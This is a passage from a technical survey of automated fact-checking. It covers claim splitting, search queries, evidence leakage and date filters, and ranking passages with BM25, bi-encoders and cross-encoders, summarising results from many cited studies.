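Prabhu's experiments used QuanTemp++, a dataset of about 15,500 real claims involving numbers or dates. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* explains that, to help build the dataset, a language model read each claim with its professional fact-check and wrote an average of 6.76 queries to collect the evidence. A working checker has no fact-check to read, so these queries show roughly the best that query writing could achieve. The other methods in the table used only the claim.

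| Queries | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 0.32 | 0.51 | 66.5% | 0.553 |
| Yes/no questions (ClaimDecomp) | 0.32 | 0.57 | 64.6% | 0.565 |
| Step-by-step plan (ProgramFC) | 0.31 | 0.52 | 65.7% | 0.566 |
| Small model trained on the fact-check queries | 0.31 | 0.56 | 66.3% | 0.573 |
| Queries written from the fact-check | 0.54 | 0.82 | 66.5% | 0.589 |

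Splitting found more evidence, but mostly far down the list of results, and the verdict model used only the top three. None of the methods improved accuracy. Macro-F1 rose because splitting helped with claims that were partly true and partly false, raising their F1 score from 0.31 to 0.36–0.37. This makes sense because such claims need evidence about both parts.

The verdict model limits what this experiment can show. A version given no evidence reached 63.2% accuracy, and its F1 score on the partly true claims was 0.47, higher than with any query method that a working checker could use. The model evidently used the search results poorly, so a better model might gain more from splitting.

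In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested claim verification without search. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had people mark the evidence for each part. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged the rumours, with a macro-F1 of 0.564 when it saw each rumour whole with all the evidence, and 0.627 when it saw each part with its own evidence and the correct verdict on that part. Repeating all the evidence after every part gave only 0.587, even with the correct verdicts.

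No working checker has those correct verdicts. Without any verdicts on the parts, separate evidence gave a score of 0.549, slightly below the score for the whole rumour. When the model predicted the verdicts itself, the score was 0.596 with separate evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Splitting seems worthwhile only if the checker can find the right evidence for each part and judge most parts correctly.

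The more parts a claim has, the more likely the checker is to misjudge at least one. Suppose a claim counts as supported only if every part is, and the checker judges each part correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets every part right 73% of the time for a three-part claim and 53% of the time for a six-part claim. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and one misleading page can cause errors in several parts. More parts also mean more search results to check. With two queries per part and ten results per query, a sentence with six parts produces 120 results.

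Parts of a split claim can also lose their context. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence in which a prime minister announces a $50 billion stimulus and the unemployment rate falls to 3.8%. The second half names no country or date, so on its own it would match statistics from many places and years. *SUCEA* tries to prevent this by restoring names. *CREDENCE* also reports that when a language model repairs its own faulty split, it can create new compound claims while breaking up the old ones.

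When Zhuang removed the added dates, PASS-FC's average accuracy across five datasets fell from 76.0% to 74.1%, the largest drop from removing any one component. Replacing its precise and broad queries with plain questions lowered accuracy to 74.7%. Zhuang also noticed that a second round of searching helped less on datasets whose claims were already split, but did not test why.

### Variety and repetition

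An extra query is useful if it finds relevant evidence that the others missed. The number of queries is a poor measure of how much new evidence they will find, because queries often overlap. When Fan and colleagues had several people write questions for the same claim, about half the questions were near-paraphrases, such as two versions of "Who invented social security". QuanTemp++ used a filter that penalised queries for resembling those already chosen, yet annotators still found some redundancy in about 84% of the query sets they examined.

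Queries with the same meaning can return different pages. PASS-FC sometimes translates its queries. The translations were 91 to 93% similar to the other queries, where 100% means identical, while the evidence they found was 83 to 87% similar to the other evidence. It is hard to say how large that difference is without a similarity figure for unrelated pages. Counting the relevant pages that no earlier query had returned would test more directly whether the new queries widen the search.

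Prabhu looked at 25 wrong verdicts for each query method. With the whole claim as the query, 11 of the 25 errors came from results that all echoed the claim. With the small model trained on the fact-check queries, this happened 4 times. ProgramFC had 6 such errors, and another 5 in which its queries were too vague. One claim concerned a vote by the Southern Baptist Convention, an American church body, on the position of women. ProgramFC's first query mentioned only that the Convention had voted 13 years ago, not what the vote was about. The samples are small, but they show that splitting a claim can replace an over-specific query with a vague one.

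### When the new wording changes the claim

One claim in the dataset by Fan and colleagues is that the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, has an "overturned record" of nearly 80%. An annotator asked what percentage of the court's rulings are overturned and found a rate of 2.5 per thousand. Another question, about the average for such courts, led to a figure of around 70%. Both figures can be right if the first is a share of all rulings and the second is a share of only those that the Supreme Court agreed to review. The claim could refer to either rate, but the first question is about all rulings. A checker that searched with only that question would conclude that the claim was wrong by a factor of more than 300.

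Adding a date can have the same effect. If a claim has no date, PASS-FC uses the date attached to the dataset's labels. It therefore turned the claim that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors into a claim about 2023, when there were 93, and returned the verdict "contradicted". A search without the year would probably have found the 2024 figure of 94 and supported the claim. The added year is correct only if the claim was about 2023.

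Splitting a claim can remove an implication that no single part contains. The politician Jim Renacci claimed that since President Obama took office, federal spending had risen by nearly 30% and the national debt by almost 50%. ClaimDecomp produced one query for each figure. According to Prabhu, both figures were correct, but the financial crisis and recession had driven the increases, and neither query covered causes. A checker could find both parts supported without examining the suggestion that Obama was responsible.

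RARR and HerO both give the original text to the model that reaches the verdict, along with the questions and evidence. The model may then detect that a question differs in meaning from the claim, but this doesn't recover any evidence the search missed because of that question.

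## Does the checker need the whole page, and which pages must it ignore?

A search result usually has a title, a web address and a snippet. Many search engines add the site's name and a publication date, and these details can help. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) describes a checker built from Google Search and the language model GPT-4o. On 200 AVeriTeC claims, its accuracy was 75.0% when GPT-4o was given titles, site names and dates, and 70.0% when it wasn't.

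To read more than the snippet, the checker must fetch the page, extract its text, and discard menus, advertisements and contact details. These steps often fail. *Give Me More Details* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) got text automatically from only 71% of its pages. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lost about a third of its pages to paywalls, PDF files and blocks on automated copying. Pages also disappear, and when Hu and colleagues tried the addresses in a four-year-old dataset, 58% no longer worked.

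Saving the pages in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. AVeriTeC comes with a store of saved pages for each claim, including the "gold" documents its annotators used as evidence. Malon found that 297 of the 500 development claims had gold documents with no extracted text. Some of these claims may still have had enough evidence, since a claim can have several gold documents. But a checker limited to the store could lose marks for missing a page it couldn't read. Partly for this reason, Malon chose live search, which usually returns a snippet even for a page that blocks copying.

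### Cutting pages into passages

A checker can cut a page at its headings or paragraph breaks. This keeps related sentences together, but the pieces vary greatly in length. A sliding window produces pieces of equal length. Chen and colleagues used a window of 30 words and moved it 15 words at a time, so a page of *n* words yields about *n*/15 − 1 passages. Their average page of 1,561 words would yield about 103. Because the windows overlap by half, any run of up to 15 words appears whole in at least one of them.

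A short passage is easy to match to a query because it contains little else. But "it rose to 12% that year" is useless if the country and the year appear two paragraphs earlier. A longer passage is more likely to include them, along with more text that has nothing to do with the claim. Chen and colleagues get around this by ranking short passages and reading longer ones:

1. A keyword search picks the ten best 30-word windows.
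2. Each window grows by 150 words on both sides, and overlapping windows merge.
3. The system keeps the four pages with the best windows.
4. A language model summarises the text from each page in relation to the claim.

For the average claim, this reduced 70,245 words of web text to 2,710 words of extracts and then to 251 words of summary.

With so much text around each window, the ranking didn't need to be precise. Ranking with the claim, or even with a professional fact-checker's explanation, instead of the system's own questions made no significant difference. But removing the summaries lowered macro-F1 from 0.345 to 0.263, partly because the verdict model could read only 512 tokens and most of the extracts didn't fit. Summaries are less necessary for current models, which can read far more, and they also introduce errors. People who compared 200 summaries with their sources rated 66%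 fully faithful, or 82.5% when the prompt included examples.

### When a snippet is enough

Hu and colleagues compared snippets with full pages for 100 real claims. Students who knew the correct verdict judged snippets sufficient to reach it in 46% of cases and full pages in 82%. Other students, who had to work out the verdict themselves, were right 40% of the time with snippets and 71% with full pages. In one case, snippets made a false claim about mRNA vaccines look true, but a full page reported that there had been no deaths in the vaccine trials.

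The students also found that 78% of the pages were not directly related to the claim, compared with 37% of the snippets. But more than half of the sentences that could serve as evidence lay within three consecutive paragraphs of a page, so a checker that finds those paragraphs can ignore most of the rest.

Karadzhov and colleagues had come to a different conclusion in 2017, seeing no need to download the pages. Their checker reached 80.0% accuracy with fetched pages and 78.3% with snippets, a difference of two claims out of the 120 tested.

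Both findings can be true, because the 2017 checker hardly used the pages. It gave its classifier only the three consecutive sentences that best matched the claim, not much more than a snippet. The classifier was also far less able than a student to follow an argument across a page, and it chose only between true and false, while Hu and colleagues used seven labels. Karadzhov and colleagues describe no cutoff date for the search, so some snippets may have come from later articles that revealed the answer.

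More recent checkers gain a little accuracy from reading the page. Malon's system uses the snippet to find the relevant passage. It looks for stretches of five sentences that contain more than 70% of the snippet's words, takes the middle one, and falls back on the snippet if it can't fetch the page. Using only the snippet lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 70.5%, or by nine claims out of 200. Showing GPT-4o the snippets of all ten results, instead of a longer extract from one page, gave 73.5%, so the additional snippets made up for most of the loss.

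For simple facts, snippets may be all a checker needs. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) used them to check claims from 50 chatbot answers, such as whether Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. With GPT-4, its system judged 91.1% of the claims correctly. In an earlier paper, a model that checked its own answers from memory scored 79.8%. A snippet can easily contain a planet's density but is less likely to contain everything needed to judge a politician's account of a budget.

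### Pages from after the claim

Some pages help a checker in tests but would not be available in real use. This evidence, called *leakage*, didn't exist when someone made the claim, or it states a professional fact-checker's verdict.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, explain why it matters so much for false claims. One of their examples is a rumour that producing Covid-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. If it were true, credible sources would probably report it. Since it is false, nobody has a reason to deny it until a fact-checker investigates and publishes an article that provides the missing counter-evidence.

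Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 75 false claims. Only 20 refutations used evidence that directly contradicted the claim. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers needed to know where the claim came from, such as a satirical article or a misread law. A checker that has only the claim's text and older pages will often find nothing decisive, and "undecided" may then be the best verdict.

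Chen and colleagues measured how much leakage inflates test scores. They argue that a checker running during a political speech can't read an article that PolitiFact will publish weeks later, so a test should hide that article too. Their system turned each PolitiFact claim into ten questions, searched Bing for each question and chose among six verdicts, from "true" to "pants on fire". It never used pages from PolitiFact. The table gives results for 200 test claims.

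| Evidence | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the claim with its speaker and venue | 25.5% | 0.275 |
| Web search, no further filter | 49.0% | 0.485 |
| Web search without fact-checking sites | 33.5% | 0.339 |
| Web search, only pages older than the claim | 33.5% | 0.380 |
| Web search with both filters | 33.0% | 0.345 |
| PolitiFact's explanation, minus the verdict | 57.5% | 0.578 |

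Unfiltered search raised accuracy by 23.5 points, while search with both filters raised it by 7.5. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit of searching came from pages that a real-time checker could not use. Either filter alone had almost the same effect on accuracy as both together, which suggests that they mostly remove the same pages, namely fact-checks published after the claim. On the 200 development claims, filtered search raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, so its real benefit is uncertain.

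Leaked pages are common in older datasets. Chen and colleagues found at least one page from a fact-checking site for 82.7% of the claims in MultiFC, whose evidence comes from unrestricted Google searches. Glockner and colleagues showed that models trained on MultiFC relied on such leaked evidence.

### How the filters fail

Checkers usually filter pages with a cutoff date and a list of blocked sites. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For each question, it set the cutoff to the day the question opened and collected around 100 pages. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% had at least one that gave away the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures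 were 81% and 55%.

Some of the pages had changed since publication. One database of missile launches was dated 2017 but included launches up to 2023. A 2016 article had a box of related stories beside it that mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages showed the wrong date. A page can also reveal the answer by what it omits. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024.

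A checker that reads only ten pages will see fewer leaks than these figures suggest. Also, a language model judged what counted as a leak, and it agreed with people on 76% of a sample. But the leaks clearly made the forecasts more accurate. El Lahib and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and a constant guess of 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions with a leaked answer, a model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked major information.

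Search services also define a page's date differently. The filter in Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools* uses the date Bing discovered the page. The filter in Brave's *Service APIs* uses a date the page reports, such as its publication or last update. Some pages have no known date, and a strict filter drops them even if they hold a law or official table years older than the claim.

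*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter check: a language model reads every result dated before the cutoff and looks for descriptions of later events. This can catch a page that was updated after its listed date, or a sidebar with newer content, but the model has to recognise which events came later.

Blocking sites has gaps too. Chen and colleagues blocked a list of fact-checking sites and any address containing "factcheck" or "fact-check", but this can miss an ordinary news story that quotes a fact-check. AVeriTeC's search tool restricts results by date, yet Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier. They call their protection against leakage approximate.

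### What the filters cost

A date filter barely changes the number of pages a search returns, because the search engine replaces the pages that the filter removes. Chen and colleagues found about 67 pages per claim with the filter and 70 without it, but the two sets had a Jaccard score of only 0.12. This score is the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across both sets, so the sets had roughly 15 pages in common. Some of the change has nothing to do with dates, since repeating the same filtered search a week later gave a score of 0.48.

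With both filters on, the evidence was often incomplete. People used the system's summaries to try to answer 161 questions about 50 claims, but the summaries contained no answer to 36% of the questions. For some claims, the only relevant evidence online was the fact-check itself, because the fact-checkers had phoned or emailed someone to check the claim.

One compromise is to hide the fact-check but keep the sources it links to. *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (2024) does this with articles from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, leaving out links to social networks and to the claim's own source. This recovers useful evidence, but a professional has already done the searching, so this setup tests only the later stages.

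These filters are for testing how a checker would handle a new claim. A deployed checker has no reason to hide a good fact-check from its user. For an old rumour, an existing fact-check is probably the best page to find, provided it covers the same claim and is still up to date. The checker should then name the organisation that wrote it. To measure how well a checker handles both old rumours and new claims, developers need two scores, one with existing fact-checks and one without.

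### Live search or a frozen store?

*INFACT* (Rothermel, Braun and colleagues, 2024) uses AVeriTeC's page store instead of live search because the store is guaranteed to contain the gold evidence, even if the page has since left the web, and because it gives the same results every time. The guarantee is less useful than it sounds, since many gold documents have no text. The store is also easier to search than the web because it holds about 1,000 pages per claim, including the right ones. It has no pages for new claims.

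Live search is closer to real use, but its results change over time. When Chen and colleagues repeated their searches after two months, the Jaccard score had fallen to 0.30, although accuracy didn't change significantly. Fang and Mackenzie call commercial search a hidden confounding factor, because a change in a checker's score may come from the search engine. They run their own search software, which combines results from five engines. They control its settings, but the results still change with the web. Saving every fetched page, along with the time it was fetched, at least lets others repeat the ranking and verdict stages on the same evidence.

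Repeating the search has become harder because search companies keep changing or closing their services. On August 11, 2025, Microsoft retired the Bing interface that Chen and colleagues had used. Its suggested replacement, Grounding with Bing Search, doesn't show developers the raw results. A language model reads them and returns an answer with links, so a checker can't filter or rank the passages itself. A newer service, Web IQ, does return titles, addresses, snippets and dates, but Microsoft offers it only to selected enterprise customers.

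Google's *Custom Search JSON API*, which gives programs access to Google's search results, is closed to new customers and ends on January 1, 2027. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* directs existing customers to an alternative that covers up to 50 domains, and those who need the whole web have to contact the company. At ten searches per claim, checking 1,000 claims costs about $50 with the old Google service and $140 with the Bing replacement, at the rate in Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing*.

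Brave still offers ordinary results with titles and snippets. In February 2026 it added a service for language models that returns the most relevant pieces of each page, so Brave now extracts the text, cuts it into pieces and does the first ranking. On July 31 it changed how it prepares these pieces, and it has since retired the old method, so requests for the February version now get the new one. Nobody can exactly repeat an experiment from June, even if the pages haven't changed.

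## How does a cross-encoder rank passages, and when does it pick the wrong ones?

Thirty web pages can easily yield more than a thousand passages, and most checkers send only a handful of them to the verdict stage. The checker chooses these by giving every passage a relevance score. It can compute the score by counting the words that the query and the passage share, comparing vectors that represent the two texts, or having a model read both texts together.

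### Three ways to score a passage

*BM25* is the usual formula for counting shared words. Its score for a passage *p* is a sum over the words *w* of the query *q*:

BM25(*q*, *p*) = Σ idf(*w*) × tf(*w*, *p*) × (*k* + 1) / (tf(*w*, *p*) + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*p*| / *L*))

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |*p*| is the passage's length and *L* is the average passage length. The idf value is higher for rarer words, much like the logarithm in tf-idf. The constants *k* (often 1.2) and *b* (often 0.75) set how much repetition and length matter.

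If only "nostrils" and "switch" count in the query "How often do your nostrils switch?", with idf values of 5 and 3, a passage of average length that contains each word once scores 8. One that contains "nostrils" three times but never "switch" scores 7.9, because each repetition adds less than the one before. If the first passage were twice as long, its score would drop to 5.7. A passage with the words "airflow changes sides every two hours" scores zero, although it answers the question.

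A *bi-encoder* can match texts that have no words in common. It turns the query and the passage into vectors separately, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*q*, *p*) = *g*(*q*) · *g*(*p*) / (|*g*(*q*)| × |*g*(*p*)|)

where *g* is the model. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. However, the model has to squeeze the whole passage into one vector without knowing the query. If a passage gives one switching time for people who are awake and another for people who are asleep, both have to fit into the same vector, along with everything else in the passage.

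A *cross-encoder* joins the query *q* and the passage *p* into one text. Its score is *h*(Encoder(*q* ⊕ *p*)), where ⊕ joins the texts and *h* is a final layer that outputs a single number. Processing the texts together lets the model relate any word in the query to any word in the passage. For example, it can link "sleep" in a query to "asleep" in a passage and to the figure beside it. The score estimates how well the passage fits the query, not whether the passage is accurate.

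### Learning what counts as relevant

A cross-encoder learns from queries paired with passages that people have marked as relevant, and with others that are irrelevant. Many developers use MS MARCO, a large collection of questions that people typed into Bing. For each query, training tries to reduce a loss such as

*L* = −log( exp(*s*⁺) / (exp(*s*⁺) + Σ exp(*s*⁻)) )

where *s*⁺ is the score of the relevant passage and each *s*⁻ is the score of an irrelevant one. Suppose the relevant passage scores 2 and two irrelevant ones score 1 and −1. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. The irrelevant passage with a score of 1 makes up 26% of the denominator and the other about 4%, and training pushes each score down in proportion to its share. An irrelevant passage that the model already scores low therefore teaches it very little. Bi-encoders can train on the same loss, with cosines as the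 scores.

For this reason, developers look for *hard negatives*, passages that seem relevant but aren't. *Checking Fact with Better Retrieval* (Hua, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines random passages, passages that share many words with the claim, and passages the model currently mistakes for relevant ones. One of its examples is the claim that the former racing driver Alexander Wurz is rarely seen without a hat. A ranker based on general similarity put passages about Wurz first, but the top two didn't mention a hat.

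The system uses a bi-encoder to shorten the list of passages and a cross-encoder to order those that remain. On FEVER claims, its recall at 20 was 88.5%, compared with 87.5% for a simpler ranker built on the language model BERT and 46.3% for BM25. Its advantage over the BERT ranker was larger near the top of the list, where order matters because a checker may read only the first few passages. Its *mean reciprocal rank*, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage, was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for the BERT ranker.

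### The cost of reading both texts

Suppose a checker writes 6 queries, fetches 5 pages for each and cuts every page into 40 passages. If each passage is paired with the query that found it, the cross-encoder has to run 6 × 5 × 40 = 1,200 times, once per pair. Scoring every passage against all six queries would take 7,200 runs. A bi-encoder needs 1,206 runs either way, one for each passage and query, and comparing the resulting vectors takes almost no time.

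Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, timed several rankers on about 60,000 pairs. At those speeds, ranking 1,200 pairs for one claim would take 0.6 seconds with BM25 on a laptop, about 4 seconds with a small cross-encoder on a data-centre processor, and about 50 seconds with a large one on a faster processor. The machines differed, so these figures are only a rough guide. With the large cross-encoder, ranking alone would take about 14 hours in an evaluation with 1,000 claims.

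Many checkers therefore shorten the list with a faster method before running the cross-encoder. The system in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) splits a claim into sub-questions, keeps the 50 best BM25 results for each, and reranks those with a small cross-encoder. In the example above, this would reduce 1,200 pairs to 300.

The cross-encoder can't recover a passage that the first step has thrown away. In the FEVER test by Hua and colleagues, BM25's first 100 results missed 31% of the gold evidence. That search covered more than five million Wikipedia pages. Reducing 200 passages to 50 is much easier, but the passages at risk are still those that share few words with the query.

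If the first step combines BM25 with a bi-encoder, one method can find such passages when the other misses them. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a question-answering test that used both methods to select between 32 and 128 passages, then used a cross-encoder to cut these to between 8 and 24. Reranking helped in several cases, but no combination was best for every language model and dataset.

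### Relevant passages that prove nothing

A passage can be about the right subject and still leave the claim undecided. A search on the claim that WikiLeaks published the first list of "black money holders" in Swiss banks found a forum post that mentions an attached "List of Black Money Holders from Wiki". The post shares most of the claim's distinctive words but is no evidence that WikiLeaks published anything. A better passage cites a 2011 tweet in which WikiLeaks said that a similar list had never appeared on its site.

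A ranker can also score useful evidence too low. A page of Howrah's polling dates helps to refute the claim about Modi's rally, but a ranker that compares the page with the claim is unlikely to score it above another report of the speech.

The WikiLeaks claim comes from DRUID, a dataset that shows how often real searches return passages of this kind. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) describe the dataset in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They built it from 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. They took the top 20 results from both Google and Bing, cut the pages into paragraphs and ranked these with a commercial model from Cohere. For each claim they kept up to five passages, including the fact-checker's own summary. Two people judged every passage for relevance and then for its stance on the claim. The stance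 labels distinguish passages that support or refute the claim from those that only lean one way, give conflicting evidence or are neutral.

The annotators found most of the passages relevant, but half of the automatically retrieved ones had no clear stance or too little information to settle the claim. Some of this surely reflects gaps in what's on the web rather than ranking errors, because there may have been nothing better to find for some claims. The dataset doesn't show how many good passages the ranker left out.

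### Six rerankers against a word count

In 2025, Hagström and colleagues tested whether rerankers, which take more compute than BM25, are better at finding useful passages. They tested six models on three datasets. Natural Questions has 3,759 questions from search-engine users, with passages from Wikipedia. LitQA2 has 124 questions about biomedical papers. From the third dataset, DRUID, they used only the 875 claims that had at least one passage that settled the claim and at least one that didn't. These claims had an average of four passages each, two of which settled the claim.

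The table shows how often each ranker put a gold passage first. The last column covers the fifth of DRUID claims where word overlap points the wrong way. Hagström and colleagues identified them by subtracting the best BM25 score among the non-gold passages from the best score among the gold ones:

*D* = max BM25(*q*, gold) − max BM25(*q*, non-gold)

The column contains the claims with *D* below −0.5.

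| Ranker | Natural Questions | LitQA2 | DRUID | DRUID, reworded prompt | DRUID, misleading overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 46% | 67% | 66% | 68% | 0% |
| Jina turbo | 56% | 61% | 69% | 72% | 13% |
| Jina base | 68% | 65% | 65% | 72% | 18% |
| Cohere | 65% | 76% | 68% | 69% | 10% |
| BGE | 68% | 78% | 73% | 77% | 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 51% | 72% | 79% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 50% | 73% | 83% | 32% |

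On Natural Questions, every model beat BM25, GPT-4o by 39 points. On DRUID, the best models were only 7 points ahead, and one was slightly behind. The way the group was chosen fixes BM25's score in the last column at zero, but not the models' scores. With two gold passages out of four, a random pick would be right about half the time, and all six models did worse. They relied on the same misleading words as BM25. On the remaining DRUID claims, they were right 77 to 85% of the time.

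Two features of DRUID probably make the models look worse against BM25 than they would in an ordinary checker. Cohere's model had already chosen the passages, so the ones it could easily recognise as useless were gone. The passages also include summaries by fact-checkers, who often repeat the claim before refuting it, and this helps BM25 because it scores passages by the words they share with the claim. When nobody has checked a claim yet, the refutation may share fewer words with it, and BM25 would lose that advantage. The study is good evidence that wording can mislead these models, but weaker evidence that BM25 is nearly as good.

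Some errors came from missing context, as when a passage makes sense only if you know which page it is from. Adding page titles raised Cohere's score from 65% to 77% on Natural Questions, but only from 68% to 71% on DRUID, probably because titles from ordinary web pages were often missing or wrong.

The reworded prompt helped GPT-4o more. It added the name of the person or group behind the claim and asked whether the claim was accurate, where the original had given only the claim. This raised GPT-4o's score by 10 points, so one sentence of instruction produced a larger gain than replacing BM25 with any of the six models. GPT-4o is now far behind the best language models, and newer ones may need less instruction to identify the kind of passage a checker wants.

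### Training on what helps the answer

A ranker can also learn this from examples. Sriram, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking*, trained one on AVeriTeC's questions and answers. Their main idea was to judge a passage by the answer it leads to:

1. For each question, BM25 picks ten passages from the web and five from the page that the annotator used.
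2. GPT-4 answers the question from each passage in turn.
3. Another model scores how closely each answer matches the annotator's, from 0 to 1.
4. Passages that lead to a score above 0.7 become positive examples, and those below 0.3 become negative ones.

Many of the negative examples were in fact relevant. Sriram and colleagues therefore trained the final version, CFR, on the positive examples plus passages that GPT-4 had judged relevant, and used passages it had judged irrelevant as the negatives. CFR is a small bi-encoder, although the same examples could train a cross-encoder. The table compares CFR with BM25 and other versions of the same bi-encoder on 200 test questions.

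| Ranker | Top passage relevant, according to GPT-4 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 47% | 48% |
| Bi-encoder, no further training | 54% | 54% |
| Trained on MS MARCO | 55% | 59% |
| Trained on the annotators' gold passages | 51% | 53% |
| Trained on GPT-4's relevance judgements | 63% | 55% |
| Trained on answers | 56% | 60% |
| CFR | 62% | 60% |

Training on GPT-4's judgements produced the most relevant top passages but few extra correct verdicts, whereas training on answers did the opposite. This is to be expected if relevance and usefulness differ. But GPT-4 also judged the relevance of the top passages, using the same instructions, so the 63% partly reflects the ranker having learned to match GPT-4's judgements. The differences in verdicts are also small. CFR beat the version trained on ordinary web searches by one point, or two questions.

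Surprisingly, training on the annotators' gold passages didn't help. Sriram and colleagues suggest that these passages had too little in common with the queries for the model to learn the connection. Word overlap with the query, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.11 for the closest gold passage and 0.25 for the top-ranked web passage.

In a further test, GPT-4 wrote six passages for each question: one that answered it indirectly, one that only looked relevant, and four that answered other questions about the same claim. For a question about how many federal judges Trump had nominated, the misleading passage discussed the nominees but not their number. CFR's mean reciprocal rank for the indirect answer was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the untrained bi-encoder and 0.75 for the version trained on MS MARCO, so training on ordinary search data again gave most of the improvement.

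### Ranking against the claim as well

CFR ranks passages against the claim followed by the question, because a short question alone can have many good answers. For example, "How was REGN-COV2 developed?" could lead to a history of this Covid-19 antibody treatment. But the claim was about whether the treatment contained fetal tissue, so the useful passage is about the biological materials used to make it.

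Ranking passages against the claim could also have helped with the nasal cycle, because the claim includes the word "sleep", which the query "How often do your nostrils switch?" had lost. The claim also includes "45 minutes", so a checker should remove the claimed value before ranking, as it would from a search query.

It is unclear how much the claim contributes to ranking. Every ranker in the AVeriTeC comparison received the claim and question together, so the results don't separate their effects. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between ranking with the claim and ranking with questions, but precise ranking hardly mattered in their system.

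### Choosing passages as a set

Even if every passage deserves its score, the top five may all cover the same part of the claim. RARR avoids this by scoring whole sets of passages. Gao and colleagues write the coverage of a set *A* as

Cover(*A*) = Σ max *S*(*qᵢ*, *e*), with the maximum taken over the passages *e* in *A*,

where *S* is the relevance score and the sum runs over the questions *qᵢ*. The invented scores below are for three questions about the claim that Modi broke election rules.

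| Passage | Did Modi speak in Howrah? | When did Howrah vote? | When must campaigning stop? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: report of the rally | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| B: another report of the rally | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| C: polling dates | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| D: campaign rules | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A checker that keeps the three passages with the highest totals chooses A, B and C, whose coverage is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. These include two reports of the rally but no campaign rules. The set of A, C and D has the best coverage, at 2.7, and contains everything needed for the verdict.

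RARR can try every set because it has only one passage per question. With six questions, there are 62 sets of up to five passages. Choosing five from 1,200 passages would mean comparing about 20 trillion sets. A practical shortcut is to start with the best single passage and keep adding whichever one raises the coverage most. If no score is negative, this reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

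Coverage still depends on relevance scores, so a passage that repeats the claim can appear to cover several questions without answering any. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) applies maximal marginal relevance to fact-checking. This method penalises repetition directly by favouring passages whose vectors are close to the claim's but far from one another. After the first copy of a rumour, further copies score lower, but a second independent source that confirms the first also scores lower, even though a checker may want to keep it.

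### Language models as rerankers

A language model can compare passages with one another instead of scoring each alone. In the study by Hagström and colleagues, GPT-4o received a numbered list of passages and returned the numbers in order of relevance, which worked well for short lists. LitQA2 has an average of 145 passages per question, so GPT-4o had to work through them 20 at a time, and it did worse than BM25. A language model can also follow a more specific instruction. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) describes a checker that splits a claim into small facts and has a language model score how much each passage helps to verify each fact.

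Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent*, compared rerankers on 30 Google results per search. They tested research questions with long answers, not fact-checking. Averaged over four benchmarks, answers scored 54.0 with Google's own order and 57.1 with a cross-encoder of 550 million parameters. Two language models with 7 billion parameters, which ranked whole lists, did no better than the cross-encoder, scoring 56.1 and 56.7.

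Their own model, RubricRanker, reached 60.1. It chooses a set of pages, and its training rewarded sets that were relevant, concise and consistent, with authoritative and up-to-date sources. Most of these criteria would suit a checker, but rewarding consistency could do harm because it favours pages that agree with one another. If good sources disagree about a claim, a ranker trained this way might drop one side, leaving the verdict stage with no evidence of the conflict.

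### From better rankings to better results

A better ranking doesn't always improve the final result much. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles with citations. Giving the system the verdict in advance raised its average score on 200 test cases from 0.313 to 0.430. Adding a cross-encoder then raised the score to 0.433, but the developers left the cross-encoder out because it cost more. A system that is given the verdict probably depends less on the ranking than one that has to work the verdict out.

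Bad passages can lower accuracy much more than a slightly better order can raise it. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 81.0% of 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly when it saw only the claim, but only 38.1% when it also received passages chosen by tf-idf.

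## How does the checker choose between supported, contradicted and undecided?

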